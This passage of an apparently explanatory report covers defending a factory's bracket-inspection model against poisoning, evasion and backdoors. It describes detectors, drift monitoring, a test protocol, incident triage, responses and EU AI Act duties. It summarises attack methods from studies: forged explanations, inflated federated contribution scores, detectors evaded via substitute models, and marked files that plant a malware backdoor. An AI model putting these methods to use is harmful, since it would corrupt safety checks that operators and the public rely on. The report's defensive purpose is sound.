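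A supplier of ready-made models could forge explanations, but someone with a stolen operator login probably couldn't. Noppel and Wressnegger call it an open question how an attacker could do so by poisoning data, and say it isn't obvious how to do it by changing only inputs or labels. Explanation checks are therefore more trustworthy for a model the company trained itself. A buyer who can only query a supplier's system would struggle to detect a manipulated explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) mentions experiments in which users would have needed an impractical number of queries to do so.

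### People who see both the output and the explanation

Whether such an attack fools someone depends partly on what they know. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes which attacks are possible when a person can compare the input, the output and the explanation. It lists the user's expertise and the purpose of the explanation among the deciding factors. An experienced inspector won't accept a misleading heatmap for an obvious crack, but might accept one for a faint line that could be a scratch.

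In *When AI Persuades*, 205 people each rated their trust in 40 answers to general knowledge and reasoning questions. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and each came with a written explanation. When people said they had relied on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

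People relied on the explanation about 65% of the time and on their own knowledge 20% to 25% of the time. The most persuasive explanations tended to have a neutral tone and cite sources or statistics. The researchers had removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, so the results describe a fairly skilled attacker. They also didn't assign people to rely on either the explanation or their own knowledge. Someone who spotted a mistake would naturally credit their own knowledge, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups of ratings.

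Heatmaps on metal parts may be less persuasive than fluent text. Still, the company could ask operators to judge a sample of brackets before they see the model's verdict and heatmap, so that some of their feedback comes from their own knowledge.

### Steering measures of data contribution

Companies that train a shared model may also measure how much each participant's data improves it. A simple method is to compare the model's accuracy with and without one participant's updates. If the shared bracket model is 94% accurate with plant C's updates and 92% without them, plant C contributes two percentage points. The federated Shapley value averages such differences over many combinations of participants. A company might naturally trust the plants with high scores and inspect those with low scores first.

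*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant can raise its own attribution score. The experiments simulated ten participants training an image classifier, each with only some of the classes. The dishonest participant added a few artificial examples from classes it lacked, chosen so that its updates resembled normal progress. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, it moved from last place to between second and seventh. Flipping labels or sending random noise never raised it above seventh.

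A common defence that discards unusual updates caught the dishonest participant in at most 2% of rounds, while picking one of the ten participants at random would have caught it in 10%. Accuracy did not reliably reveal the attack either, as it changed by between −4.4 and +7.1 percentage points. The larger rises suggest that the artificial examples sometimes helped, in which case the participant had partly earned its higher score.

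According to the paper, the attacker can't see other participants' updates, but the published algorithm uses the median honest update as a reference, which would require seeing them. The experiment shows that a high contribution score doesn't prove honesty, but it didn't test whether a plant could inflate its score and insert a backdoor at the same time. Singh and colleagues check feature importance rather than contribution scores, so these results don't show whether their method would also fail.

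### Training the detector on attacks

One response is to train a detector on attacks designed to evade it. Lapid and colleagues did this by repeatedly attacking their detectors and adding the successful attacks to the training data. The average AUC against adaptive attacks rose to between 0.98 and 0.99. At a 5% false alarm rate, at most 2% of attacks succeeded on average. The classifier didn't change, so it lost no accuracy.

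But the two adaptive attacks in the test come from the same earlier paper, and the researchers had used one of them for training. Both kept every pixel change below the same limit, about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who wipes oil over a scratch isn't bound by that limit. The attacks made little progress after the first few steps, which could mean the detector had become robust, or that these attacks no longer suited it, as with Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomised detector. Finding out which is true would require a new attack designed for the retrained detector.

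Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, an overview from the Dutch research organisation TNO, point out that nobody knows all future attacks and advise repeating the training periodically with newly discovered attacks. They add that defences which only hide the information an attacker uses to calculate changes can fail, because the attacker can train a substitute model instead.

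Training on attacks can protect explanations too. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, found that ordinary adversarial training made a classifier's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps harder to manipulate. It worked better than defences designed for explanations, and it also worked against types of attack that the defender hadn't anticipated. It took about a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes for versions that attacked the explanations during training.

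The defences Hahnemann and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5 to 22 percentage points. On the bracket line, that would mean 50 to 220 more wrong verdicts per 1,000 brackets, compared with the 20 that operators normally override. This strengthens the case for a separate detector, which Perales Gomez and colleagues' results also support. Hahnemann and colleagues tested only manipulated inputs, so their results don't apply to a supplier's backdoored model.

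### Combining signals and explanation methods

Brink and colleagues note that using several detectors forces an attacker to evade all of them. This helps less if the detectors all examine the same photograph, because malware on the camera computer can adjust the photograph until it passes every one. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built as a second neural network were the easiest to bypass. In Kravchik and colleagues' test on artificial signals, running two detectors together made the attack much slower, but it still succeeded.

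It is better to combine signals from different sources. An attacker who controls the camera can falsify the photograph, and therefore the score and heatmap computed from it, but can't alter the physical bracket that an auditor inspects. Someone with an operator's login can falsify labels and ratings, but not the known answers for planted parts. A random audit is equally likely to catch a bad bracket however well the attacker evades the software, as long as the attacker can't predict which brackets the auditors will choose.

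Engineers can also use several explanation methods together. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) reports that averaging their heatmaps resists manipulation even by an attacker who knows the model and the methods. The idea is that an altered picture that fools one method often doesn't fool another.

The evidence is less clear for altered models. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) cites work in which changing the model's weights fooled all the explanation methods considered. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, by contrast, fooling one method generally left the others intact. The paper predicts that an attacker could target several at once but reports no test of this. Agreement among several methods therefore offers some reassurance about a supplier's model, but not proof.

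Disagreement between explanations isn't proof of an attack either. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) note in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* that explanations of image models often disagree when the input, the model or the method changes. The company would have to measure how much its chosen methods disagree on ordinary brackets before treating disagreement as an alarm. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 methods, so choosing one at random for each check would make the attacker's task harder.

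### Keeping reference data secret

Attackers can evade some detectors without seeing the data behind them. Carlini and Wagner split the digit pictures in half and trained a detector on one half. Their attacker trained a copy on the other half and designed attacks against the copy, and 98% of these also fooled the original detector. Another detector compares pictures with a reference set, and an attacker who had only the 5% of pictures that the defender hadn't used still evaded it, with no extra alteration to the pictures.

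Someone who can photograph a few hundred brackets could probably do the same, so keeping the golden dataset secret gives limited protection against evasion. The company still has to prevent anyone from editing the dataset.

Secrecy works better for random choices, because an attacker can't reconstruct them from similar data. If software draws a new random sample of brackets to audit each shift, knowing last month's samples doesn't help the attacker. The same applies to the dots and stickers that engineers paste onto reference photographs to look for backdoors. If they use the same ten every month, an insider can build a backdoor that responds to a different one.

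### A test protocol

A company or researcher could test a detector as follows:

1. **Separate the data by time and by user.** Train the detector on January to June, set the threshold on July and August, and test it on September to December. Leave some operators out of the training data completely, to check that the detector hasn't just learned individual habits. The malware experiment in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* used a similar division by time, with apps from 2014 for training and from 2015 and 2016 for testing.
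2. **Include attacks that the detector never saw in training.** They should differ in kind as well as in settings. For a detector trained on pixel changes, that might mean old photographs replayed by malware, or oil on the part.
3. **Vary the share of poisoned data.** The test could use 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The smallest shares show how much an attacker can do unnoticed, and the run at 0% shows how often the detector raises an alarm for no reason.
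4. **Include an adaptive attack.** People who didn't build the detector should get full details of it and a fixed amount of time. An attack succeeds only if the model makes the intended mistake and the detector stays silent. If the first attempt fails, the testers should find out why and try again. They should then repeat the test with only the knowledge that an operator or supplier would have.
5. **Report false alarms per shift.** Carlini and Wagner recommend giving the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is ten alarms a shift if the detector checks 1,000 brackets, but only one every five shifts if it checks 20 corrections. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, or one alarm a shift, it would have to check about 3,000 clean brackets without a false alarm. These should come from many different shifts, because false alarms tend to cluster.
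6. **Compare the detector with a simple rule.** This could be a control chart, a check of who was on shift, or a limit on how grainy a photograph may be. If the rule catches as many attacks with the same number of false alarms, the company should use the rule.

The table shows which of these conditions some of the main studies met. A dash means the study didn't meet the condition or didn't report doing so. "Partly" in the false alarm column means the study gave a combined measure, such as AUC or an F1 score. No study in the table separated its data by both time and user, so that condition has no column.

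| Study | Attacks not used in training | Several shares of bad data | Adaptive attack | False alarm rate | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugeja and Persson (room reports) | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Vasalou and colleagues (heating) | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | – |
| Kravchik and colleagues (water plant) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | – |
| Shakhovska and colleagues (explanation drift) | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
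| Singh and colleagues (federated learning) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |
| Rožanec and colleagues (shaver pictures) | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Fidel and colleagues (SHAP signatures) | Partly | – | – | Yes | – |
| Meskini and colleagues (sensor readings) | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
| Sharma and colleagues (network traffic) | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Lapid and colleagues (photographs) | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | – |

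The simple rule in Shakhovska and colleagues' study was to watch accuracy. Of the two studies with a fully adaptive attack, only Kravchik and colleagues' used industrial data, and their detector examined sensor readings, not people's feedback. A company that wants to rely on operators' corrections or ratings for detecting attacks would have to run the adaptive test itself.

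## Deciding whether an alarm is an attack, and responding

Even a detector that does well against adaptive attackers will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose operators on the bracket line enter 10,000 feedback records, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of the malicious records and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average it flags 9.5 malicious records and

0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5

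honest ones. About 500 of the 509 alarms are false, so any single alarm has less than a 2% chance of being an attack. An engineer who spends five minutes on each would need more than 42 hours to find nine or ten false labels.

Further evidence can raise that 2% quickly. Before the alarm, the odds that a record is malicious are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A malicious record is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely to trigger the alarm as an honest one, so the alarm raises the odds to 19 to 999. If a second check of the same quality also flags the record, the odds rise to 361 to 999, a probability of 27%. A third flag raises the probability to 87%.

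This only works if the checks' errors are independent, so the second and third checks should use evidence other than the photograph, such as the bracket itself or the staff roster.

### What a drift detector measures

Companies often use drift detectors to notice when a model has started to go wrong. These programs detect change, whatever its cause. The drift detection method (DDM) tracks the model's error rate and raises an alarm when that rate climbs well above its lowest level so far. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) compares the averages of older and newer stretches of data and drops the older stretch if they differ too much.

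EDDM, the early drift detection method that Manuel Baena-García and colleagues published in 2006, counts the cases between one error and the next. Its score is the average gap plus twice the standard deviation. After the first 30 errors, it compares the current score with the highest so far. In the usual settings, it gives a warning when the score falls below 95% of that maximum and declares drift when it falls below 90%.

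Suppose operators override one bracket in 50, at random intervals. The average gap is 50 brackets and the standard deviation is also about 50, so the score is about 150. Then the override rate doubles, and the average gap shrinks to 25. EDDM averages over all the gaps since it started, so the score falls gradually. If EDDM had recorded 100 gaps before the change, the score would fall below 135 after about 40 more overrides. At 25 brackets per override, that takes 1,000 brackets, or one shift.

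The score also varies by chance. With 100 random gaps, its standard error is about 12%, more than the 10% fall that counts as drift. A high early score that arose by chance can set a high maximum, and EDDM may then declare drift when the score merely returns to normal.

Many ordinary events cause real changes in the error rate. A worn punch leaves burrs that look like cracks in photographs. A new supplier's coating reflects more light, and a failing lamp makes every picture grainier. A badly trained new inspector overrides correct verdicts, which looks the same in the log as someone doing so with a stolen login. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a new X-ray machine can change the format of the images a model receives.

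### Drift detectors under attack

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested whether drift alarms coincide with poisoning. They used traffic records from connected devices and five classifiers that learn from each record as it arrives, and flipped between 0% and 100% of the training labels. In these runs, none of the alarms from the drift detector EDDM fell on a record with a flipped label. When they added noise to the measurements instead, at most one alarm per run fell on an altered record. In one run, that was one alarm out of 24.

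EDDM also raised alarms when there was no poisoning. Across the five standard classifiers, it raised 41 alarms with no labels flipped, 49 with 40% flipped and 47 with all of them flipped.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Three of the five classifiers trained on honest labels were 94.2% accurate and had exactly the precision and F1 score of a program that always gives the more common answer. Every published run with those scores has 13 alarms, and every run that matches a program that always gives the less common answer has 10. In those runs, EDDM was apparently reacting only to the order in which the two kinds of traffic arrived.

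The lack of overlap between alarms and flipped labels is also odd, because when every training label is false, any alarm on a training record has to fall on a flipped one. Either the alarms came from other records, such as test data, or the software matched them wrongly. Exact overlap is a strict test in any case, because a false label harms later predictions. The study is therefore poor evidence that drift detectors miss label flipping, but it does illustrate how many alarms they can raise without an attack. Nwokoye and colleagues warn against treating drift as proof of poisoning, and they plan to repeat the runs and test other datasets.

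*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies an attacker who has to get past both a malware classifier and a drift detector. In most of the tests, the detector picks the 500 most unusual files from a month's collection of several thousand, and a human analyst blocks any malware among them. The attacker knows 10% of the original training data, trains a substitute model on it, and computes one change to apply to every malicious file.

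The two detectors in the study measure how unusual a file is in different ways. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers and flags files that lie far from the centre of every class. Transcendent compares a file's distance from the boundary between the classes with those of known class members. Suppose good brackets cluster around 10 on some scale and the boundary with cracked ones is at 5. An altered bracket at 30 is far from the centre, so CADE would flag it. Transcendent would not, because the bracket is further from the boundary than a typical good one.

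Larger changes succeeded more often against the classifier alone, with the success rate on one dataset rising from about 78% for the smallest change to as much as 100% for the largest. Against the classifier and CADE together, making an already large change larger could lower the success rate, because the extreme values made the files look unfamiliar.

Poisoning had a similar limit. The attacker added a hidden mark to harmless files, left their labels correct, and got them into the training data. As few as 100 of these files could make the classifier pass almost all malware with the same mark. But adding more could make the combined attack less successful. CADE's network had to tell the marked files apart, so it spread them out, away from the centre of the harmless class. In one setting, the average distance of marked malware from that centre doubled as the number of marked files rose from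 100 to 1,000.

A drift alarm may therefore catch a heavy-handed attacker, but its absence doesn't rule out a careful attack. The study also shows that a drift detector can help poisoned files get into the training data. Yang and colleagues assumed that the defender retrains on the files the detector ranks as most unusual, so the attacker only had to make the poisoned files unusual enough to be selected. A factory that collects odd-looking brackets for the next retraining has the same weakness.

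### Tracing a shift to its source

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose mapping what influences what, both inside an AI system and in the world around it. When a measurement shifts, engineers use the map to look first for the part of the system where the shift started, then for the component of that part that changed. If no component changed, they consider whether a change in the outside world could explain the shift.

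On the bracket line, the supplier and the punch affect the bracket. The bracket, lamp and lens affect the photograph, and the photograph and model version determine the verdict. The verdict, the bracket and the operator affect whether there is an override. If one of these changes while everything that directly affects it stays the same, the shift started there.

Suppose operators normally override 1% of verdicts on brackets from supplier A and 6% on brackets from supplier B, and B delivers 20% of the brackets. The overall rate is

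0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%

One month the rate rises to 4%. If B now delivers 60% of the brackets, the old rates for each supplier give

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%

and the new mix of suppliers explains the whole rise. If B still delivers 20% but the rate for A's brackets has gone from 1% to 3.5%, the overall rate is again 4%. This time something has changed in how the line handles A's brackets, and the search has to continue there.

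An attack appears on such a map as a change without a recorded cause, but so does an ordinary change whose cause nobody thought to include, so the procedure can fail to tell them apart. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the maps, which require records linking each decision to the data behind it.

Engineers can also reproduce a suspected cause and see whether it has the same effect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this with older data whose correct answers are known. In one example, recorded listening falls at a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Either people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a fault is replacing some people's listening data with zeros, in which case their behaviour hasn't changed.

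The table shows the average error in estimates of the model's F1 score when engineers assume each cause.

| What really happened | Assume nothing changed | Assume people changed | Assume the data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Assuming the wrong cause was worse than assuming nothing had changed. In the main experiments, reproducing both kinds of change together generally gave better estimates. However, the faults were simulated, none of the tests involved an attacker, and for most tests the researchers assumed that engineers had already identified the faults.

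Suppose false rejects on the bracket line rise from 10 to 30 a shift, and an engineer measures an 8% drop in the lamp's brightness. The engineer darkens 1,000 verified photographs by 8% and runs the model on them. If that adds 18 false rejects, the dimmer lamp accounts for nearly all of the rise, but if it adds only two, there must be another cause. The engineer can't tell from this test whether the lamp aged or someone turned it down.

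### Five checks, in order

The following procedure applies these ideas to a group of alarms. It is inferred from the studies in this and earlier sections, and no one has tested it as a whole. Similarly, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related tools for deployed models and found that many propose designs or prototypes but fewer test them in realistic production settings.

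The engineer starts with the log, because every later check relies on it. They confirm that the chain of hashes is unbroken, that the model's hash matches the registered one, and that each correction came from someone who was on shift. A gap in the log doesn't prove an attack, since a network failure can also cause a gap. But until the engineer has explained it, they should rely on the physical brackets instead of the records.

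The engineer next checks the sensor by cleaning the lens and photographing a reference bracket, first with that camera and then with a separate one. They also compare a file taken directly from the camera with the copy the model received. If the two files differ, something altered the picture after the camera took it, which rules out a dirty lens as the cause of the difference but not a fault in the compression software.

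After that, the engineer compares overrides across users, shifts and batches. If six operators share the work equally and one account entered 24 of 30 extra overrides, the cause probably lies with that account. It could be a stolen login, a dishonest operator, a new employee or the only inspector who can see a new kind of crack. A conversation with the operator may settle this in minutes. If everyone's overrides rose at the same hour, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the camera, the model or the material.

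The fourth check is to run the disputed photographs through an older, trusted model. If the old model is right and the new one is wrong, the new model may have been poisoned, or an attacker may have tuned the photographs to evade it. To tell which, the engineer runs the new model on fresh photographs of the same brackets. The errors will usually persist if the model was poisoned, and should disappear if the photographs were tuned. This test doesn't work if the attacker altered the bracket itself, for example with oil, so the engineer should also clean the bracket and photograph it again. Cleaning could also remove a backdoor's blue dot, so the engineer should keep a picture of the original marks.

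Finally, someone who doesn't work on the line relabels a sample of brackets without seeing the verdict, the heatmap or the earlier label. This check comes last because it takes the most time and the earlier checks show which brackets to choose. A random 60 of the 10,000 records would have a 6% chance of including at least one of the 10 malicious records. A random 60 of the 509 flagged records would have about a 70% chance, and the chance is higher if the earlier checks point to one account.

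The reviewer will also disagree with some honest labels. If 5% of corrections are normally wrong, the reviewer should reject about three in 60. Rejecting 12 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but could plausibly be due to poor training.

| Check | Points to poisoning | Points to evasion | Points to an ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Corrections from someone off shift, or rewritten entries | Entries are intact, but the stored photograph doesn't match the bracket | Entries are intact, and the trouble began with a delivery or repair |
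| Sensor | Camera works normally, but the model is still wrong | The model received a different picture from the one the camera took | The reference bracket looks dim, blurred or dirty |
| Users and shifts | Odd corrections come mainly from one account | Several operators object to the same few brackets | The pattern follows a batch, a machine or a new employee |
| Older model | Only the new model is wrong, even on fresh photographs | The errors disappear with fresh photographs | Both models are wrong about a new material |
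| Relabelling | Reviewer rejects the corrections | Reviewer agrees with the operators, but the model's photograph supports the verdict | Reviewer agrees with the operators, and the photograph shows why |

A single row is rarely enough to decide. Old poisoning, for instance, may come from a supplier or from an account that no longer exists, so comparing users reveals nothing. If the "trusted" older model was already poisoned, both models make the same mistakes and the attack looks like a new material. Two attacks can also occur together.

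### Choosing a response

The company doesn't need to finish all five checks before it acts, because some responses are cheap and easy to undo.

| Response | Effect on poisoning | Effect on evasion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze retraining | Prevents more damage, but the current model stays poisoned | None on current errors; keeps altered photographs out of training | The model falls behind real changes |
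| Quarantine feedback | Keeps suspicious labels out of the next model | None | The model doesn't learn from honest corrections among them |
| Roll back the model | Removes the damage, if the older version is clean | None, or only temporary | The model loses what it has learned since |
| Switch to manual operation | Bypasses the poisoned model | Works if people inspect the actual parts | Labour, delay and human error |
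| Notify the supplier | Helps once the supplier repairs the model or data | Helps once the supplier improves the model or its defences | Time, and disclosure of plant data |

Freezing model updates has almost no downside at first on a line that retrains monthly. If an alarm comes a week after the last retraining, the engineers have about three weeks to investigate before they miss an update. But a system that learns from every click, like Abbas and colleagues' memory bank, stops learning from corrections as soon as it is frozen, so operators will have to reject the same harmless mark repeatedly.

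Quarantining affects mostly honest people. In the example at the start of this section, 98% of the flagged records come from honest people, and these may include the first reports of a new defect. The company should therefore store the flagged records, have someone check them, and return the good ones to the training data. It should also keep the bad ones as evidence and as possible examples for training a detector.

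A rollback has to restore a version of the model from before the first false label, and the company may not know when that was. Going further back is safer but loses more of what the model has learned from genuine feedback. Suppose a fifth of brackets have a new coating, and the older model wrongly rejects 10% of these. That adds 20 false rejects to each shift of 1,000 brackets, which would double the usual number of overrides and push it past the control limit, so the rollback itself could set off another alarm. Repeated rollbacks also discourage the people whose feedback the company needs, as in the heating study.

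As in the heating study, a reset doesn't stop evasion, because the restored model still receives the manipulated inputs. Pixel changes tuned to the newer model may not work on an older one, but the attacker can tune them again. The company has to repair the camera, remove the malware or clean the parts, and inspect brackets by hand until then.

Automatic resets after every drift alarm create a further risk. Nwokoye and colleagues note that poisoned data can trigger false drift alarms and so cause premature resets. An attacker who knows an old model's weakness could also use false overrides to bring that model back, so a person should approve each rollback.

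Manual inspection is the only response in the table that deals with both attacks at once. Inspecting 1,000 brackets at 30 seconds each takes 8.3 hours, so this response needs about one extra inspector on every shift. The company could reduce the work by inspecting only the affected type or batch, if the earlier checks have identified one.

If a company bought its model ready-made, the supplier may be the only one who can repair it, and other customers may have the same problem. Before contacting the supplier, the company should save a copy of the model file and the log, in case the supplier replaces the model remotely or someone at the supplier planted the backdoor.

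None of these responses deals with brackets the model has already passed. The company can use the serial numbers in the log to find the ones the model passed during the suspicious period, hold those still in the warehouse, and decide whether to recall the others.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to cause mistakes. Developers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but it doesn't set a detection rate or a limit on false alarms.

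The Act divides the work between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. A factory that builds a model for its own line can be both. The main duties related to alarms are:

- Logging. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the same text, the purposes of these logs include identifying risks and supporting monitoring after sale.
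- Monitoring after sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, some of which may come from deployers. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says this is also key for systems that continue to learn.
- Reporting. Under Article 26, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, a deployer who identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

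Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but that may be too short to trace slow poisoning. If someone has been poisoning a model for a year, a company that deletes everything after six months has lost the record of how the attack began, and perhaps the last clean version of the model.

These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary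 template, by 2 September 2027.

Many inspection models will probably never be high-risk, because the amended Act excludes AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety, such as checking the print on a shaver. The exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health or safety, as it might if the brackets hold up something heavy. Even then, a model under Annex I is high-risk only if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. A company would need legal advice on whether a model that inspects parts in a factory counts as a component of a product.

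According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The European Union will instead add matching requirements to its machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot arm whose AI keeps it from hitting people could fall under those rules, but a camera that only sorts brackets probably wouldn't.

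### Official guidance

Government agencies have published guidance, but it is voluntary. The 2025 NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues supplies common names for attacks and reviews possible defences, but it doesn't give a procedure for deciding whether a particular alarm is real. Its terms are useful in an incident report because a supplier learns much more from "evasion" or "backdoor" than from "the AI was hacked".

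The principles from CISA and its partners are closer to what a plant needs because they cover AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people in charge of important decisions and to include AI in their incident response plans. For the bracket line, the plan should name someone on every shift who may switch off the model and start manual inspection, so that a night crew doesn't have to wait for an engineer while cracked brackets go to packing.
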